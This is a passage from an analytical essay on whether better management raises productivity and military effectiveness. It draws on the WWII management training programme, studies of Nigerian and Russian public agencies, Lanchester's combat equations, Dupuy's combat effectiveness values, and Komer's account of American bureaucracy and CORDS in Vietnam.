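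The government wanted to give all three courses to all 11,575 firms that applied, but it had too few instructors. 48% of the applicants received no training and only 7% received all three courses. To save time, the programme trained each instructor to teach a single course. Instructors usually went back to their home area, taught there for a limited period and then returned to their old jobs. The training a firm received therefore depended heavily on which instructors were available nearby when it applied.

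Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, treat this accident as a substitute for a lottery. They compare trained and untrained firms from the same county and industry that had applied on the same date. In the five years before the training, the two groups had followed the same trends in sales, productivity and profitability. Fifteen characteristics, including size and number of strikes, did not predict which firms would be trained.

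Bianchi and Giorcelli found no relationship between the supply of volunteer instructors and the characteristics of local firms and counties. This is evidence against the possibility that places with many instructors also had unusually public-spirited or well-run employers. Unlike a real lottery, the check cannot rule out unrecorded differences, but the main alternative explanations look weak.

Trained firms were 6% more productive than untrained ones within a year and 27% more productive after ten years. Their sales lead reached 21.7% in the eighth year and then fell to 16%. After ten years, 90% of the trained firms were still in business, against 64% of the untrained applicants. The main estimates cover only firms that survived throughout, which could bias the comparison because more of the untrained firms had dropped out. Bianchi and Giorcelli tried removing either the strongest or the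 weakest quarter of the trained firms to compensate, and the results changed little.

These effects are surprisingly large for courses that lasted ten hours and cost the government less than $90 per trainee in today's money, but two details make them more believable. The firms' accounts show improvements mainly in the areas their managers had studied. For example, strikes became less common after Job Relations, and stocks of unused materials fell after Job Methods. Suppliers and customers of the trained firms also began to adopt the same practices, which could plausibly explain why the gains kept growing.

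Job Relations, the course on managing people, had the largest effect on every measure of performance. Kellogg Insight's *Do Manager Training Programs Boost Companies’ Productivity?* (2020), which covers an earlier draft of the research, reports that this course worked better when middle managers took it than when top executives did. Bianchi suggests that middle managers better understand what motivates their staff. Training in stock control worked better when top executives took it, perhaps because they can more easily collect information from several departments.

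In a separate article, *Creating the "American Way" of Business*, Giorcelli concludes that the government's investment in management was "pivotal for winning WWII". The timing of the programme makes this doubtful. Only 8% of the trained firms received their first course before 1943, and for most of the others the war ended within three years of the training. The 27% gain therefore came in the 1950s.

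By a rough calculation, the programme added about 1.2% to American manufacturing output during the war. Bianchi and Giorcelli estimate that the applicants employed 40% of American manufacturing workers, and about 52% of the applicants received training. The calculation assumes a 6% gain at the trained firms. If the applicants had employed every manufacturing worker, the addition would still be only about 3%. The true wartime figure may be somewhat higher, because the gain kept growing after the first year and firms in the supply chain also benefited.

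Giorcelli also points to a second programme, which gave free college-level courses to nearly 1.8 million engineers, scientists and managers. Firms whose managers took the courses became up to 7% more productive within 18 months. Germany invested little in this kind of education. The two programmes probably raised American industrial output, but gains of a few per cent cannot show that the Allies would have lost without the programmes.

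### Public agencies in Nigeria and Russia

Evidence from private factories may not apply to an army, which is a public agency with no profits to guide it and officers who often have jobs for life. In each sector that the World Management Survey covers, government-owned organisations have lower average scores, mostly because they promote people by length of service and seldom retrain or move those who perform badly. The survey report is inconsistent about the effect of ownership, though. It also describes public hospitals and schools as managed at least as well as private ones, and suggests that strong unions and managers' lack of freedom may matter more.

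Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied the Nigerian civil service. They used independent engineering assessments to measure how much of each of 4,700 public projects had been completed, then surveyed management in the agencies responsible, using questions adapted from the work on private firms. Agencies that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects. Those that made more use of incentives and monitoring completed less, and the 2013 version of the paper puts the difference in completion rates at 14%.

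The second result is the opposite of what the World Management Survey's scoring implies, since it treats strong monitoring and incentives as good management. Rasul and Rogger explain that officials have many duties and the incentives reward the wrong ones. If a department judges an engineer by how many reports he files, for example, he will spend less time visiting the well he is supposed to be building. Bosses in these agencies also judge performance partly by their own opinion, which encourages officials to please them, as Tullock would have expected.

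The Nigerian evidence is correlational, so the cause could run the other way. A ministry might monitor an agency closely because the agency has a history of unfinished projects, or grant autonomy to one that has already earned its trust. Still, the result fits the military case for mission orders and gives reason to doubt that better monitoring of subordinates will fix a poor organisation.

The Nigerian agencies never started 38% of the projects. If better management had got all of them under way, the number of projects started would have risen by 61%, a far larger gain than any in the factory studies. The recoverable loss is smaller, though, if agencies lacked the money for some of these projects or politicians announced others without meaning to build them.

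Purchasing allows a cleaner comparison because different offices often buy the same thing. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) examined 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia and found that the officials and organisations in charge of buying accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for narrowly defined items. Buyers who paid low prices also did better on measures of the quality of spending, so they were not simply saving money by accepting worse goods.

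The 39% is a share of the variance in prices, not of the budget. Suppose the price of a printer cartridge has a standard deviation of 20% around its average. If sellers and market conditions were identical, differences between buyers would still produce a standard deviation of about 12%. Offices with poor buyers would then often pay 12% more than the average price, and offices with good buyers 12% less.

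Best and colleagues also tested a policy that gives domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding. It substantially improved purchasing, but only where ineffective officials were in charge. This is a reason for caution about introducing a reform everywhere because it succeeded in one agency. An army that already buys well, for example, might gain nothing from a rule that helped a less effective one.

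### Why poor practices persist

Ignorance seems to be part of the reason so many organisations do without better management, even if it pays for itself within a year. The Indian owners had often never heard of daily factory meetings or formal limits on stock. They knew that other firms measured defects, but did not believe that doing so would raise their own profits. Managers in many countries are also poor judges of how well they manage, according to the World Management Survey report, so those who most need help may not look for it.

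Ignorance can't fully explain poor management, because the American government offered its training free and more than half of the eligible war contractors did not apply. The printed course materials were on sale after the war, yet Bianchi and Giorcelli found no sign that the contractors that had not applied tried to use them. Bianchi told Kellogg Insight that he does not know why firms neglect good practices.

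One likely reason is that American firms faced little competitive pressure, since demand at home was growing quickly and the war had damaged many foreign factories. Japanese companies took up the American courses, and the course on methods became the main inspiration for Toyota's system of continuous improvement. American firms renewed their interest in training only in the late 1970s, when Japanese products threatened their position. In the Indian textile industry, too, competition had failed to drive out badly managed firms. Well-managed firms could not easily expand and take customers from the others, because the managers of the good firms had no time to run more plants.

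An army at peace faces even less competition than these firms did. No government closes its army because a foreign army it has never fought is more efficient, and an officer who neglects maintenance may retire before anyone finds out.

Changing management practices is also expensive, even when the advice is free. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen treat management as a kind of capital that wears out unless a firm keeps investing in it. They estimate that it wears out faster and costs more to adjust than machinery and buildings do. Half of the Indian practices lapsed within nine years, which is consistent with this view. To maintain a reform, an organisation's senior people must keep giving it their time, and in most large organisations, including armies, they have little to spare.

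Information technology has raised productivity most in firms that also gave their staff more freedom and rewarded them for performance. In one study, retail banks that bought computers without reorganising the work gained little, and the same may well be true of AI tools.

### Applying the results to armies

Like these firms, armies store spare parts, repair vehicles, teach recruits and buy fuel, and the civilian evidence probably applies fairly well to that work. Better management could plausibly help a badly run repair depot return 15% to 25% more vehicles to service with the same staff. That would be valuable even without counting any fighting strength the extra vehicles add, but it is much less than the doubling a reformer might hope for after hearing that an army wastes half its resources.

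Better management could yield larger gains than the civilian figures suggest. These figures leave out losses that all existing organisations share. A completely new kind of organisation might recover some of those losses, but existing firms provide no evidence of how much. Some agencies also perform much worse than the average factory, as the Nigerian projects show, and an army that performed as badly could gain far more than 25% by reaching an ordinary standard.

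Time matters more in war than in business. The Indian consultants needed five months to introduce their practices, and after a year the American trainees had achieved less than a quarter of their eventual gain. A government that begins such a reform when war breaks out will probably see only the early part of the benefit. It could get most of the benefit by starting ten years earlier, provided that its officers keep up the new routines through a decade in which nothing tests them.

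Factory managers can also learn quickly whether a change has worked. A mill, for example, makes the same cloth every day and can count the faults each evening. Many military tasks, such as maintaining aircraft, offer similar feedback, but commanding a division in battle does not, because battles are rare and differ from one another. Even in the American programme, firms that had to make very different products during the war gained less from the training than firms that kept making their usual products.

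Finally, nobody in these studies was trying to make the reforms fail. Indian weavers did not have to hide their delivery schedules from an enemy who might attack the shipments. The trained American firms did no measurable harm to the untrained contractors near them, probably because the economy was growing fast enough for both to sell more. Two armies at war have no growing market to share, and when one begins to supply its front more efficiently, the other has a strong reason to attack the depots and railways that made the improvement possible.

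## Statistical studies of what wins battles

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American experts forecast how many soldiers the United States would lose. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) reports that the best forecast was three times too high and that most were more than ten times too high. Iraq had plenty of troops and tanks, but its army used them much less effectively than the forecasters expected. Political scientists and military analysts have looked for the causes of such surprises in records of each side's troops, weapons and losses in past battles.

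### Biddle's theory of force employment

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that victory depends heavily on *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1914 guns had become so deadly that soldiers who crossed open ground in large groups were likely to die, and later weapons have mostly extended the distance at which exposure is fatal. Successful armies have therefore learned to reduce their exposure, using methods Biddle calls the *modern system*.

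Under the modern system, soldiers use cover, hide and spread out, so that one shell can't kill many of them. When some have to move, others fire at the enemy to keep his head down, which is called suppression. Small units choose their own routes, because a long line advancing in step cannot follow the folds of the ground. Infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft protect one another, which is known as combined arms. On a larger scale, commanders defend in depth, hold troops in reserve, and concentrate forces at a few points, leaving the rest of the front thin.

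Numbers and technology still matter in this theory, but force employment determines how much. A longer-ranged gun is far less useful against troops who have dispersed and hidden than against troops in the open. Biddle therefore expects better weapons to widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that haven't, but to make little difference between two armies that have both mastered it. Extra soldiers help only if they survive long enough to fight. On this view, equipment counts overstated the strength of Iraq in 1991 and understated that of the North Vietnamese army of 1965–72, which used poor weapons well.

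Little about this way of fighting is secret, but many armies can't do it. An army that wants small units to choose their own routes has to train thousands of junior leaders and trust them, as it must with mission orders. A ruler who fears a coup may prefer officers who wait for instructions, in which case the lost fighting power is not recoverable.

Biddle supports the theory with a formal model and case studies of battles. Comparing armies that use the modern system with armies that don't would not show how much an army could gain by changing only its tactics, because those that use it probably also have better schools and equipment.

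Older explanations mostly credit superior numbers or technology, but the evidence for them is weak. The Dupuy Institute, which collects data on battles, notes in *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) that nobody has found good evidence even for the popular rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Biddle himself rated the record of predictions based on force employment as poor.

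### Converting skill into numbers

Suppose each soldier in a well-run army fights twice as well as an enemy soldier. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for calculating how many more soldiers the enemy would need to make up the difference.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be their effectiveness, meaning how many enemy soldiers each one puts out of action in an hour. Lanchester assumed that with modern weapons every soldier can aim at an enemy and, after hitting him, move on to the next. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

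$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A.$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant during the fight. If it is positive, side A has soldiers left when side B has none. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so analysts call this the *square law*. Numbers are squared because each extra soldier adds to his own side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

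The two sides are evenly matched when $B/A = \sqrt{\alpha/\beta}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of soldiers on each side and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their respective effectiveness per soldier. If A's soldiers are twice as effective, B needs $\sqrt{2}$ times as many, so 1,414 of B's soldiers could fight 1,000 of A's to a draw.

Lanchester's *linear law* describes fighting in which soldiers can't aim at individuals. Artillery that fires blindly into a wood hits more people if the wood contains more people, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

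$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha AB.$$

The constant quantity is now $\alpha A - \beta B$, so a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers. The enemy would need 2,000 ordinary soldiers to match 1,000 who were twice as effective.

| Advantage per soldier | Extra enemy numbers that cancel it (square law) | Extra enemy numbers that cancel it (linear law) |
|---|---|---|
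| 25% | 12% | 25% |
| 100% | 41% | 100% |
| 300% | 100% | 300% |

Good management has brought factories gains of about 25%. If a gain of that size carried over fully into combat, an enemy could cancel it under the square law by bringing one extra soldier for every eight.

The value of a good decision also depends on which law applies. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) explains that Lanchester devised his model to illustrate the principle of concentration. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers face 1,000 equally good enemies, but their commander catches the enemy split into two groups of 500 and fights them one at a time. Under the square law, he has 866 soldiers left after beating the first group and 707 after beating the second. He would also have 707 left if he fought all 1,000 enemies at once with soldiers who were twice as effective. One good decision can therefore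 be worth as much as doubling every soldier's effectiveness. Under the linear law, the commander gains nothing by dividing the enemy, and neither side has anyone left.

Execution can matter just as much. A transport service that gets twice as many of an army's soldiers to the battle quadruples the army's strength under the square law but only doubles it under the linear law.

### How well the laws fit real battles

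Neither law fits most battles well. The Dupuy Institute (2018) describes an early study by Engel that found reasonable agreement between calculated and actual American casualties on Iwo Jima, but that battle suited the model unusually well because the Japanese defenders could neither retreat nor bring in reinforcements.

Campaigns on land have been harder to fit. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that a single square-law battle didn't match the data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. Three successive battles did, with a new one starting every six or seven days, but so did a model in which casualties stayed constant within each period. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from that whole campaign, including air sorties, and concluded that neither law fitted.

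*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used detailed daily records of both battles. The equations explained only about 30% of the variation in the Ardennes data, and the different laws fit about equally well. When a separate analysis of Kursk by Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops who were fighting each day, the linear law explained 62% of the variation and the square law 29%.

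In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the Dupuy Institute lists nine tests in a row that failed to establish the square law and did little better with the linear law. The institute has its own combat model, which gives it a motive to criticise Lanchester's, but other researchers ran eight of the nine tests without its knowledge. All nine used data the institute had developed, so faults in its methods could have affected them all.

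A simpler check compares the two sides' losses. Under the square law, if both sides are equally skilled, an army with twice the numbers should lose soldiers at half the enemy's rate. Under the linear law, the ratio of losses should not depend on numbers. The Dupuy Institute compared force ratios with casualty ratios in battles from 1600 to 1991 and found no clear pattern. This fits the linear law somewhat better, though one would also expect it if no simple law held.

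Real battles break Lanchester's assumptions in many ways. Much of an army is out of range at any moment, units usually retreat long before the last soldier falls, and the attacker on one day may be the defender on the next. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, tried to improve the fit by adding variables for tactics and for when the battle shifted. Extra variables almost always improve the fit to data that researchers already have, so the test is whether they also improve the fit to another battle.

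One study of Korean War battles did much better. Its model predicted casualties to within 1 to 13% when the simulated units had to follow the real units' tactics. Tactics therefore seem to explain much of what numbers alone don't, as Biddle's theory would suggest, but a forecaster doesn't know them in advance. Without that information, Lanchester's laws give only a rough estimate of the value of skill. An army twice as effective per soldier might match an enemy 1.4 to 2 times its size, but the figure for a given battle could easily fall outside that range.

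### Dupuy's attempt to measure skill

The conversion also requires knowing that the soldiers are twice as effective. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to measure effectiveness from battle results. His organisation, which later became the Dupuy Institute, built models that estimate each side's combat power from its troops, weapons and circumstances. If a side does better than the model predicts, the difference becomes its *combat effectiveness value*, or CEV. For example, a side with half the enemy's combat power that fights to a draw gets a CEV of about 2.

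The obvious objection to a CEV is that it is calculated from the result it is supposed to explain. *Validating A Combat Model* (Lawrence 1997) describes a test on 76 battles from the First World War onwards. Researchers first ran the model as if both sides were equally effective, and it predicted the right winner in 68% of cases. They then used the output to calculate a CEV for each battle and ran the model on the same battles with those values, which raised the score to 84%. The improvement is unsurprising, because the CEVs gave the model information about how each battle ended.

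Always predicting victory for the larger side would have been right in 67% of the battles. Without CEVs, an elaborate model of weapons and terrain was barely more accurate than that.

Lawrence acknowledges that the second run would be meaningless if an army's CEVs varied widely from one battle to another. Some CEVs look sensible. American forces averaged 1.6 against the North Vietnamese army and 1.8 against the Viet Cong, though these averages come from only three and six battles. Other values seem to hide faults in the model. In several Second World War battles the German defenders had unusually few casualties, and this sometimes produced a CEV of 1.3 for the British or Canadian attackers that Lawrence could not explain. The researchers had also multiplied all First World War casualty figures by four in advance, because they knew the model would not fit otherwise.

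The battles after 1945 give better evidence. The larger side won only 47% of them, so numerical superiority did not predict the winner. The first run gave the wrong winner or an incorrect draw in eight battles, and assigning a CEV of around 2 to the better-trained side corrected seven of these errors. An analyst could have known before the battle which side was better trained, but the size of the advantage still came from the outcome. A convincing test would calculate an army's CEV from some of its battles and use it to predict the others.

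Other measures of strength can reflect past success. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) reports that in conventional wars between 1932 and 2003, control of the air predicted the winner better than other well-known factors. But a country often gains control of the air by defeating the enemy's air force, so the measure partly records that the country was already winning.

### Numbers, morale and schooling

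Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, looked directly at which traits winners shared, without using combat models. They treated victory much as an economist treats a factory's output, with numbers, leadership, morale and surprise among the inputs. In battles from 1600 to 1973, superior numbers remained crucial, and leadership, morale and surprise continued to matter despite advances in weapons.

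The evidence on morale and leadership depends on ratings by Dupuy's organisation. The Dupuy Institute describes its 1983 study for the US Army as a compilation of 600 land battles that includes "judgmental assessment" of the factors behind each outcome. Someone who knows that an army collapsed may well rate its morale as low, so morale would seem to predict defeat even if it didn't. Basic facts were unreliable too. In 1984, military historians checked 159 entries for eight of the battles and judged 67% wrong and another 18% questionable. The army had the data corrected in 1986 and 1987, but nobody knows how many mistakes remain.

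Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, used a later version of the same data but left out the subjective ratings. They removed duplicate entries, which left 381 battles since 1900, of which 223 had enough information to analyse. They measured effectiveness by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's, so an attacker with a low ratio counted as effective whether or not it took the ground it wanted.

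Biddle and Long compared this ratio with each side's troop numbers and heavy weapons, and with four traits of its country: democracy, years of schooling, recent coups and main religion, a crude measure of culture. Troop numbers had no significant effect. Attackers from better-educated countries lost fewer soldiers for each defender lost, while attackers whose countries had suffered more coups than the defender's in the previous five years lost more. Democracy seemed to help when the researchers ignored the other national traits, but it did harm once they included those traits.

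The finding on numbers seems to contradict Rotte and Schmidt because the two studies measured different things. An army can lose three soldiers for every one the enemy loses and still win if it has enough soldiers. Beckley quotes an old Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, "but what happens when the eleventh Russian shows up?" Casualty ratios are a reasonable measure of how well soldiers fight, but they leave out the advantage in numbers that often decides the battle. Henderson and Bayer, in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, studied the outcomes of whole wars and found that military capabilities mattered most, followed by wealth and then democracy.

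Even so, the materially weaker side has won about half of all modern wars. Biddle treats this as evidence that counts of resources are poor measures of power. Beckley objects that an obviously weaker country usually gives way without fighting. Wars therefore tend to break out when the weaker side has a compensating advantage, such as greater resolve, which makes resources look less important than they would if countries fought at random.

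Biddle and Long's result on schooling is fragile. Their full analysis explained 42% of the variation in casualty ratios. Without the religious categories, it explained only 8%, and schooling no longer had a significant effect. The two most influential categories covered very few countries. One consisted of the United States fighting Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other of Israel fighting its Arab opponents between 1948 and 1982. Biddle and Long acknowledge that something besides culture might have distinguished these armies.

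The sample is effectively smaller than 381 battles, because they all come from fewer than 15 wars. An army that fights 30 battles in one war draws on the same schools, officers and political system in each. Those battles provide a lot of information about that army but little new evidence on whether education makes armies in general more effective.

### Skill and wealth

Countries with good schools and few coups also tend to be rich. Beckley added income per head to Biddle and Long's data. The effect of schooling shrank to almost nothing, and the cultural differences that had favoured Western armies and Israel were no longer significant.

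Biddle and Long's figures imply that an attacker whose country had twice the defender's schooling per head would lose about 17% fewer soldiers per defender lost than an attacker whose country had the same schooling as the defender's. After Beckley's adjustment for income, the difference falls to about 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. In Beckley's analysis, twice the defender's income per head would reduce the attacker's relative losses by about 27%. These estimates assume that both studies used natural logarithms.

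Beckley argues that rich countries fight better partly because they can afford to train, so some of the effect of wealth may come from skill. Soviet T-62 tank engines reportedly wore out within 500 hours, so the army stored its tanks and used them only once or twice a year for special exercises, which gave crews little practice. Attributing the resulting losses entirely to poor equipment or entirely to the crews would miss part of the cause.

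Income per head also reflects how well a country runs its organisations, as the surveys by Bloom and colleagues suggest. If good management also helps an army maintain its tanks, then part of the effect Beckley attributes to wealth is really an effect of good organisation. The analysis could also easily understate the value of skill, because years of primary and secondary schooling are a poor guide to what a sergeant knows, and when two related traits both affect the outcome, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately.

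*Who wins wars?*, a recent study by Federle, Rohner and Schularick, isolates the effect of money better. It exam
ines more than 700 interstate disputes, using changes in world commodity prices as a source of unexpected income. A jump in the oil price makes an oil exporter richer without making its officers more competent. These windfalls raised a country's chance of winning, mainly by allowing it to spend more on its military. According to the press release, published by the science news service idw, an increase in military spending worth 10% of GDP raised the chance of success by 32 percentage points. That is an enormous increase in spending. If the relationship is proportional, an extra 1% of GDP would add about three points. The press release calls all the disputes "wars", although the paper does not.

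Democracy and coups both remain significant after the adjustment for wealth, and both are associated with worse fighting. In Beckley's analysis, an attacker whose country had suffered more recent coups lost about 60% more soldiers for each defending soldier lost, slightly more than Biddle and Long's figures imply. Coups may not cause the poor performance, since a failing state could have both coups and bad soldiers. But rulers who fear their own officers have well-known reasons to purge them, rotate them and keep them from talking to one another, all of which make an army worse at fighting.

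### The commander and the army

The battle data provide much less evidence about the value of better decisions. The standard data sets don't record which plans a commander considered or what he knew when he chose. They don't even describe how each side used its forces. Biddle and Long assume that differences in tactics come largely from underlying national traits, such as education and relations between soldiers and politicians.

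Biddle and Long could not explain 58% of the variation. Weather, terrain, luck and errors in the data all contribute to that remainder, so commanders cannot be credited with all of it.

The effect of a commander's choices is also hard to separate from the quality of the army that carries them out. A night march around the enemy's flank is a good plan only for troops who can find their way in the dark. The same general with a poorly trained army might sensibly choose a frontal attack, which would look unimaginative in the records. The staff colleges that train good generals also train the other officers, so good plans and good execution usually appear together.

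Researchers could learn more if armies assigned their generals at random and each general fought many battles. In practice, governments send trusted commanders to the fronts they care about most, often with the best troops and the most supplies, and dismiss generals who lose. A general who inherits a strong army may build a reputation for brilliance, and one sent to rescue a collapsing front may lose his job for a defeat that nobody could have prevented.

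## Case histories of armies held back by their own organisation

Unlike the battle data, a case history can follow one decision from the leader's office down to the people who carry it out. One of the most detailed is Robert Komer's *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), which examines why the United States achieved so little in Vietnam with almost 550,000 troops at the peak, thousands of aircraft and more than $150 billion. Komer had been a CIA analyst and a White House aide before he went to Saigon in 1967 to manage *pacification*, the effort to protect South Vietnam's villages and win them over from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South.

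### Standard methods in an unfamiliar war

In Komer's account, each agency did what it already knew how to do, regardless of the policy. This explanation resembles Allison's model of organisational routines, though Komer warns against treating bureaucracy as the main cause of the failure.

When American advisers took over from the French in the mid-1950s, their instructions made internal security the main task of the South Vietnamese army. But their recent experience was in Korea, and they built large divisions to stop a Korean-style invasion from the north. Meanwhile the Viet Cong were gaining control of the countryside. The local guards and militias that might have protected the villages received less than 20% of what the two governments spent on South Vietnam's forces between 1958 and 1965, and hardly any American advisers worked with them until 1964.

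American combat troops, who arrived in Vietnam in force in 1965, fought much as they had trained to fight the Soviet army in central Europe. Their commanders adopted a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. It failed mainly because the enemy could limit their losses by avoiding battle, and could replace those losses with recruits and reinforcements from North Vietnam. The American command in Saigon later accepted that enemy strength had grown by 42,000 in 1966.

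The Pentagon's Systems Analysis office studied small engagements from that year and concluded that the number of American troops had little effect on the rate of enemy losses. Under Lanchester's square law, more troops should inflict losses faster, but the law assumes that both sides stay and fight.

Civilian agencies had similar habits. The State Department dealt with the government in Saigon as it would with any sovereign ally, even when that government was collapsing. Supplies ordered through the Agency for International Development, which managed American aid, took around 18 months to reach Vietnam.

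Familiar methods sometimes worked well. In South Vietnam, the same aid agency paid for imports to hold down prices, as it had in South Korea and Taiwan. Inflation averaged 25 to 30% a year between 1965 and 1969, whereas retail prices had risen by 750% in the first year of the Korean War. The routine succeeded because the agency had dealt with wartime inflation before.

### The incentives that kept the methods in place

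Ambitious American officers in Vietnam wanted to command American units. Advising the South Vietnamese did less for their careers, and advising on pacification did less still. Many good officers volunteered for pacification anyway, but the promotion system pushed the best people away from work that was officially considered essential.

Most American soldiers in Vietnam served for 12 months and most combat commanders for only six, so people left their jobs almost as soon as they had learned them. John Vann, one of the best-known American advisers, complained that the United States had "one year's experience twelve times over". But short tours also spread the danger more fairly, helped morale and made it politically easier to send conscripts. Longer tours would have produced a more experienced army but lost some public support, so better management could not have recovered all of the lost experience.

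The choice of aircraft involved a similar trade-off. Komer reports that the Navy and Air Force preferred to use expensive Phantom jets in Vietnam, where cheaper propeller planes would have done, because using Phantoms got them more Phantoms. That was wasteful in Vietnam but sensible for services that regarded the war as temporary and the Soviet threat as permanent.

The measures of success were harder to defend. Commanders seldom knew what their bombs and shells had hit, so superiors tended to judge air and artillery units by how many sorties they flew or how much ammunition they fired. A unit could improve its record without hurting the enemy. On the ground, the main measures were enemy bodies counted, the ratio of losses on the two sides, and weapons captured. These suited a strategy of attrition, but they left out the civilian casualties and refugees that turned villagers against the government.

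Few people in Saigon had reason to question the figures. Komer quotes two former Pentagon officials, Enthoven and Smith, who observed that a staff officer who defended a policy other than the official one could expect worse performance reports and slower promotion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, did not set up a group to analyse the war until late 1967, and did not let it examine basic questions.

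### Why leaders who saw the problem could not correct it

Many senior American officials understood the problems in Vietnam. General Maxwell Taylor, a former ambassador in Saigon, recalled that it was never difficult to decide what should be done there, but almost impossible to get it done in a reasonable time. In November 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Johnson that American troops, whether 470,000 or 570,000, had no prospect of killing enemy soldiers as fast as the enemy could replace them.

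The generals asked for about 200,000 more troops for Vietnam in 1967 and again in 1968, and Johnson approved only a small increase each time. Yet nobody sent the field commander a new strategy, and American forces continued to pursue attrition. When civilians proposed new guidance in 1968, the Joint Chiefs questioned whether sending it was proper.

President Johnson could limit troops and bombing targets in Vietnam because the military had to ask him for them. He had much less control over how the military fought. Nobody below him was responsible for the whole war. Washington left most of it to its officials in Saigon, where the ambassador was nominally in charge but let the US commander there run military operations.

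An early attempt to fix this had failed in 1961. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, proposed a presidential task force with authority over every agency's work in Vietnam. The State Department objected, partly because its ambassador would have had to report to a Pentagon official, and the task force became an ordinary committee.

McNamara's civilian analysts were also better at criticising attrition than at replacing it. They wanted more pacification, but no large agency specialised in it before 1967. An order to prioritise pacification would have gone to departments that lacked the staff and training to carry it out.

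Officials in Washington sometimes showed poor judgement too. After the Tet offensive of early 1968, in which communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam, they concluded that the pacification programme was finished. Komer says it had suffered far less than they thought. He had a personal interest in saying so, but the programme did expand rapidly later that year.

### What CORDS changed

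In May 1967 Johnson put all American support for pacification under one organisation, Civil Operations and Revolutionary Development Support (CORDS). Its head, Komer, was a civilian with an ambassador's rank who served directly under the American commander, General Westmoreland. CORDS brought together about 4,000 military and 830 civilian advisers. Johnson made it part of the military command because the army controlled most of the people and equipment it needed. The civilian agencies had opposed this, but Komer thought it gave civilians more influence over pacification than they had ever had.

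Soldiers and civilians in CORDS supervised each other and wrote each other's performance reports, so an officer who neglected pacification could now damage his career. Joint teams worked in all 44 provinces and 250 districts. Separate field evaluators reported directly to the leadership, so it didn't have to rely entirely on the district teams' accounts of their own work. CORDS also sent 353 small teams to train the neglected militias on the job.

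American and South Vietnamese spending on pacification rose from less than $600 million in 1966 to about $1.5 billion in 1970. In March 1968, 59% of the population lived in places that officials rated at least "relatively secure". By the end of 1971, over 96% did.

That comparison makes the programme look better because March 1968 was the low point after the Tet offensive. CORDS had also developed the rating system itself, and Komer admits that the system had many weaknesses. The Viet Cong had lost heavily in their 1968 offensives, a coup in Cambodia in 1970 diverted North Vietnamese forces, and American troops had driven large enemy units away from most populated areas. Nobody can separate the effects of these events from those of CORDS. There is stronger evidence that the new organisation changed what Americans did. They had called pacification important for years, but they started doing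 it on a large scale only once an agency existed for it.

CORDS did not change the rest of the war. In the 1968 financial year, the United States spent almost $14 billion on bombing and offensive operations, about 16 times what it spent on pacification and related civilian programmes.

The Pentagon used a similar remedy for weapons. In 1966 McNamara gave one office the money and authority to build a barrier of electronic sensors against infiltration from North Vietnam. Its director later testified that this had cut development time to a quarter of the usual five to seven years, or about 15 to 21 months. If he was right, most of the normal delay was avoidable. But events overtook the barrier before the Americans could complete it, so faster development did not guarantee a useful result.

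### The objection that the war was unwinnable

An essay in The American Interest, written during the American occupation of Iraq, questions how much these failures mattered. Komer never claims that South Vietnam would have survived if the Americans had carried out their policies perfectly. By the early 1970s the Viet Cong were collapsing and the countryside was much safer. North Vietnam then attacked with a conventional army, including hundreds of tanks in 1972, and conquered the South in 1975. On this reading, South Vietnam lost the war even though the United States had more or less defeated the insurgents.

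The invasions also make the American advisers of the 1950s look less foolish, because they had prepared South Vietnam for the kind of attack that eventually destroyed it. Their mistake was partly timing, since the insurgents were the more urgent danger in the years before 1965, when Komer thinks pacification had its best chance.

Komer himself says that the weakness of the South Vietnamese government may have been the greatest limit on what the Americans could achieve. He regrets that the Americans never set up a combined command, which would have given them more influence over the choice of South Vietnamese officers. The British had run a unified campaign against insurgents in Malaya, but Malaya was their colony. In Vietnam the United States claimed to be helping an independent country, and taking command of its army would have made that claim hard to believe. Some of the inefficiency therefore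 came from working with an independent ally.

The essay also describes McNamara's failure as a failure of leadership. He had concluded that the United States could not win with the troops it was willing to send, but he neither insisted on withdrawal nor resigned. If the war could not be won with acceptable losses, the decision to continue did more harm than the way the agencies carried it out, and a more efficient bureaucracy might only have prolonged the war.

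*On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (Wohlstetter, 1968) raised a broader objection four years before Komer's report. Wohlstetter was replying to Richard Barnet, who had argued that the American security bureaucracy led the country into foreign wars by exaggerating threats and finding uses for every new weapon. Wohlstetter pointed out that General George Marshall greatly overestimated the Soviet army in the late 1940s, yet the United States did not intervene to save the Nationalists in China. The United States had also cancelled many weapons, including the Skybolt missile and a nuclear-powered aircraft. If bureaucracy can explain both intervening and staying out, it doesn't explain why a government chose one over the other.

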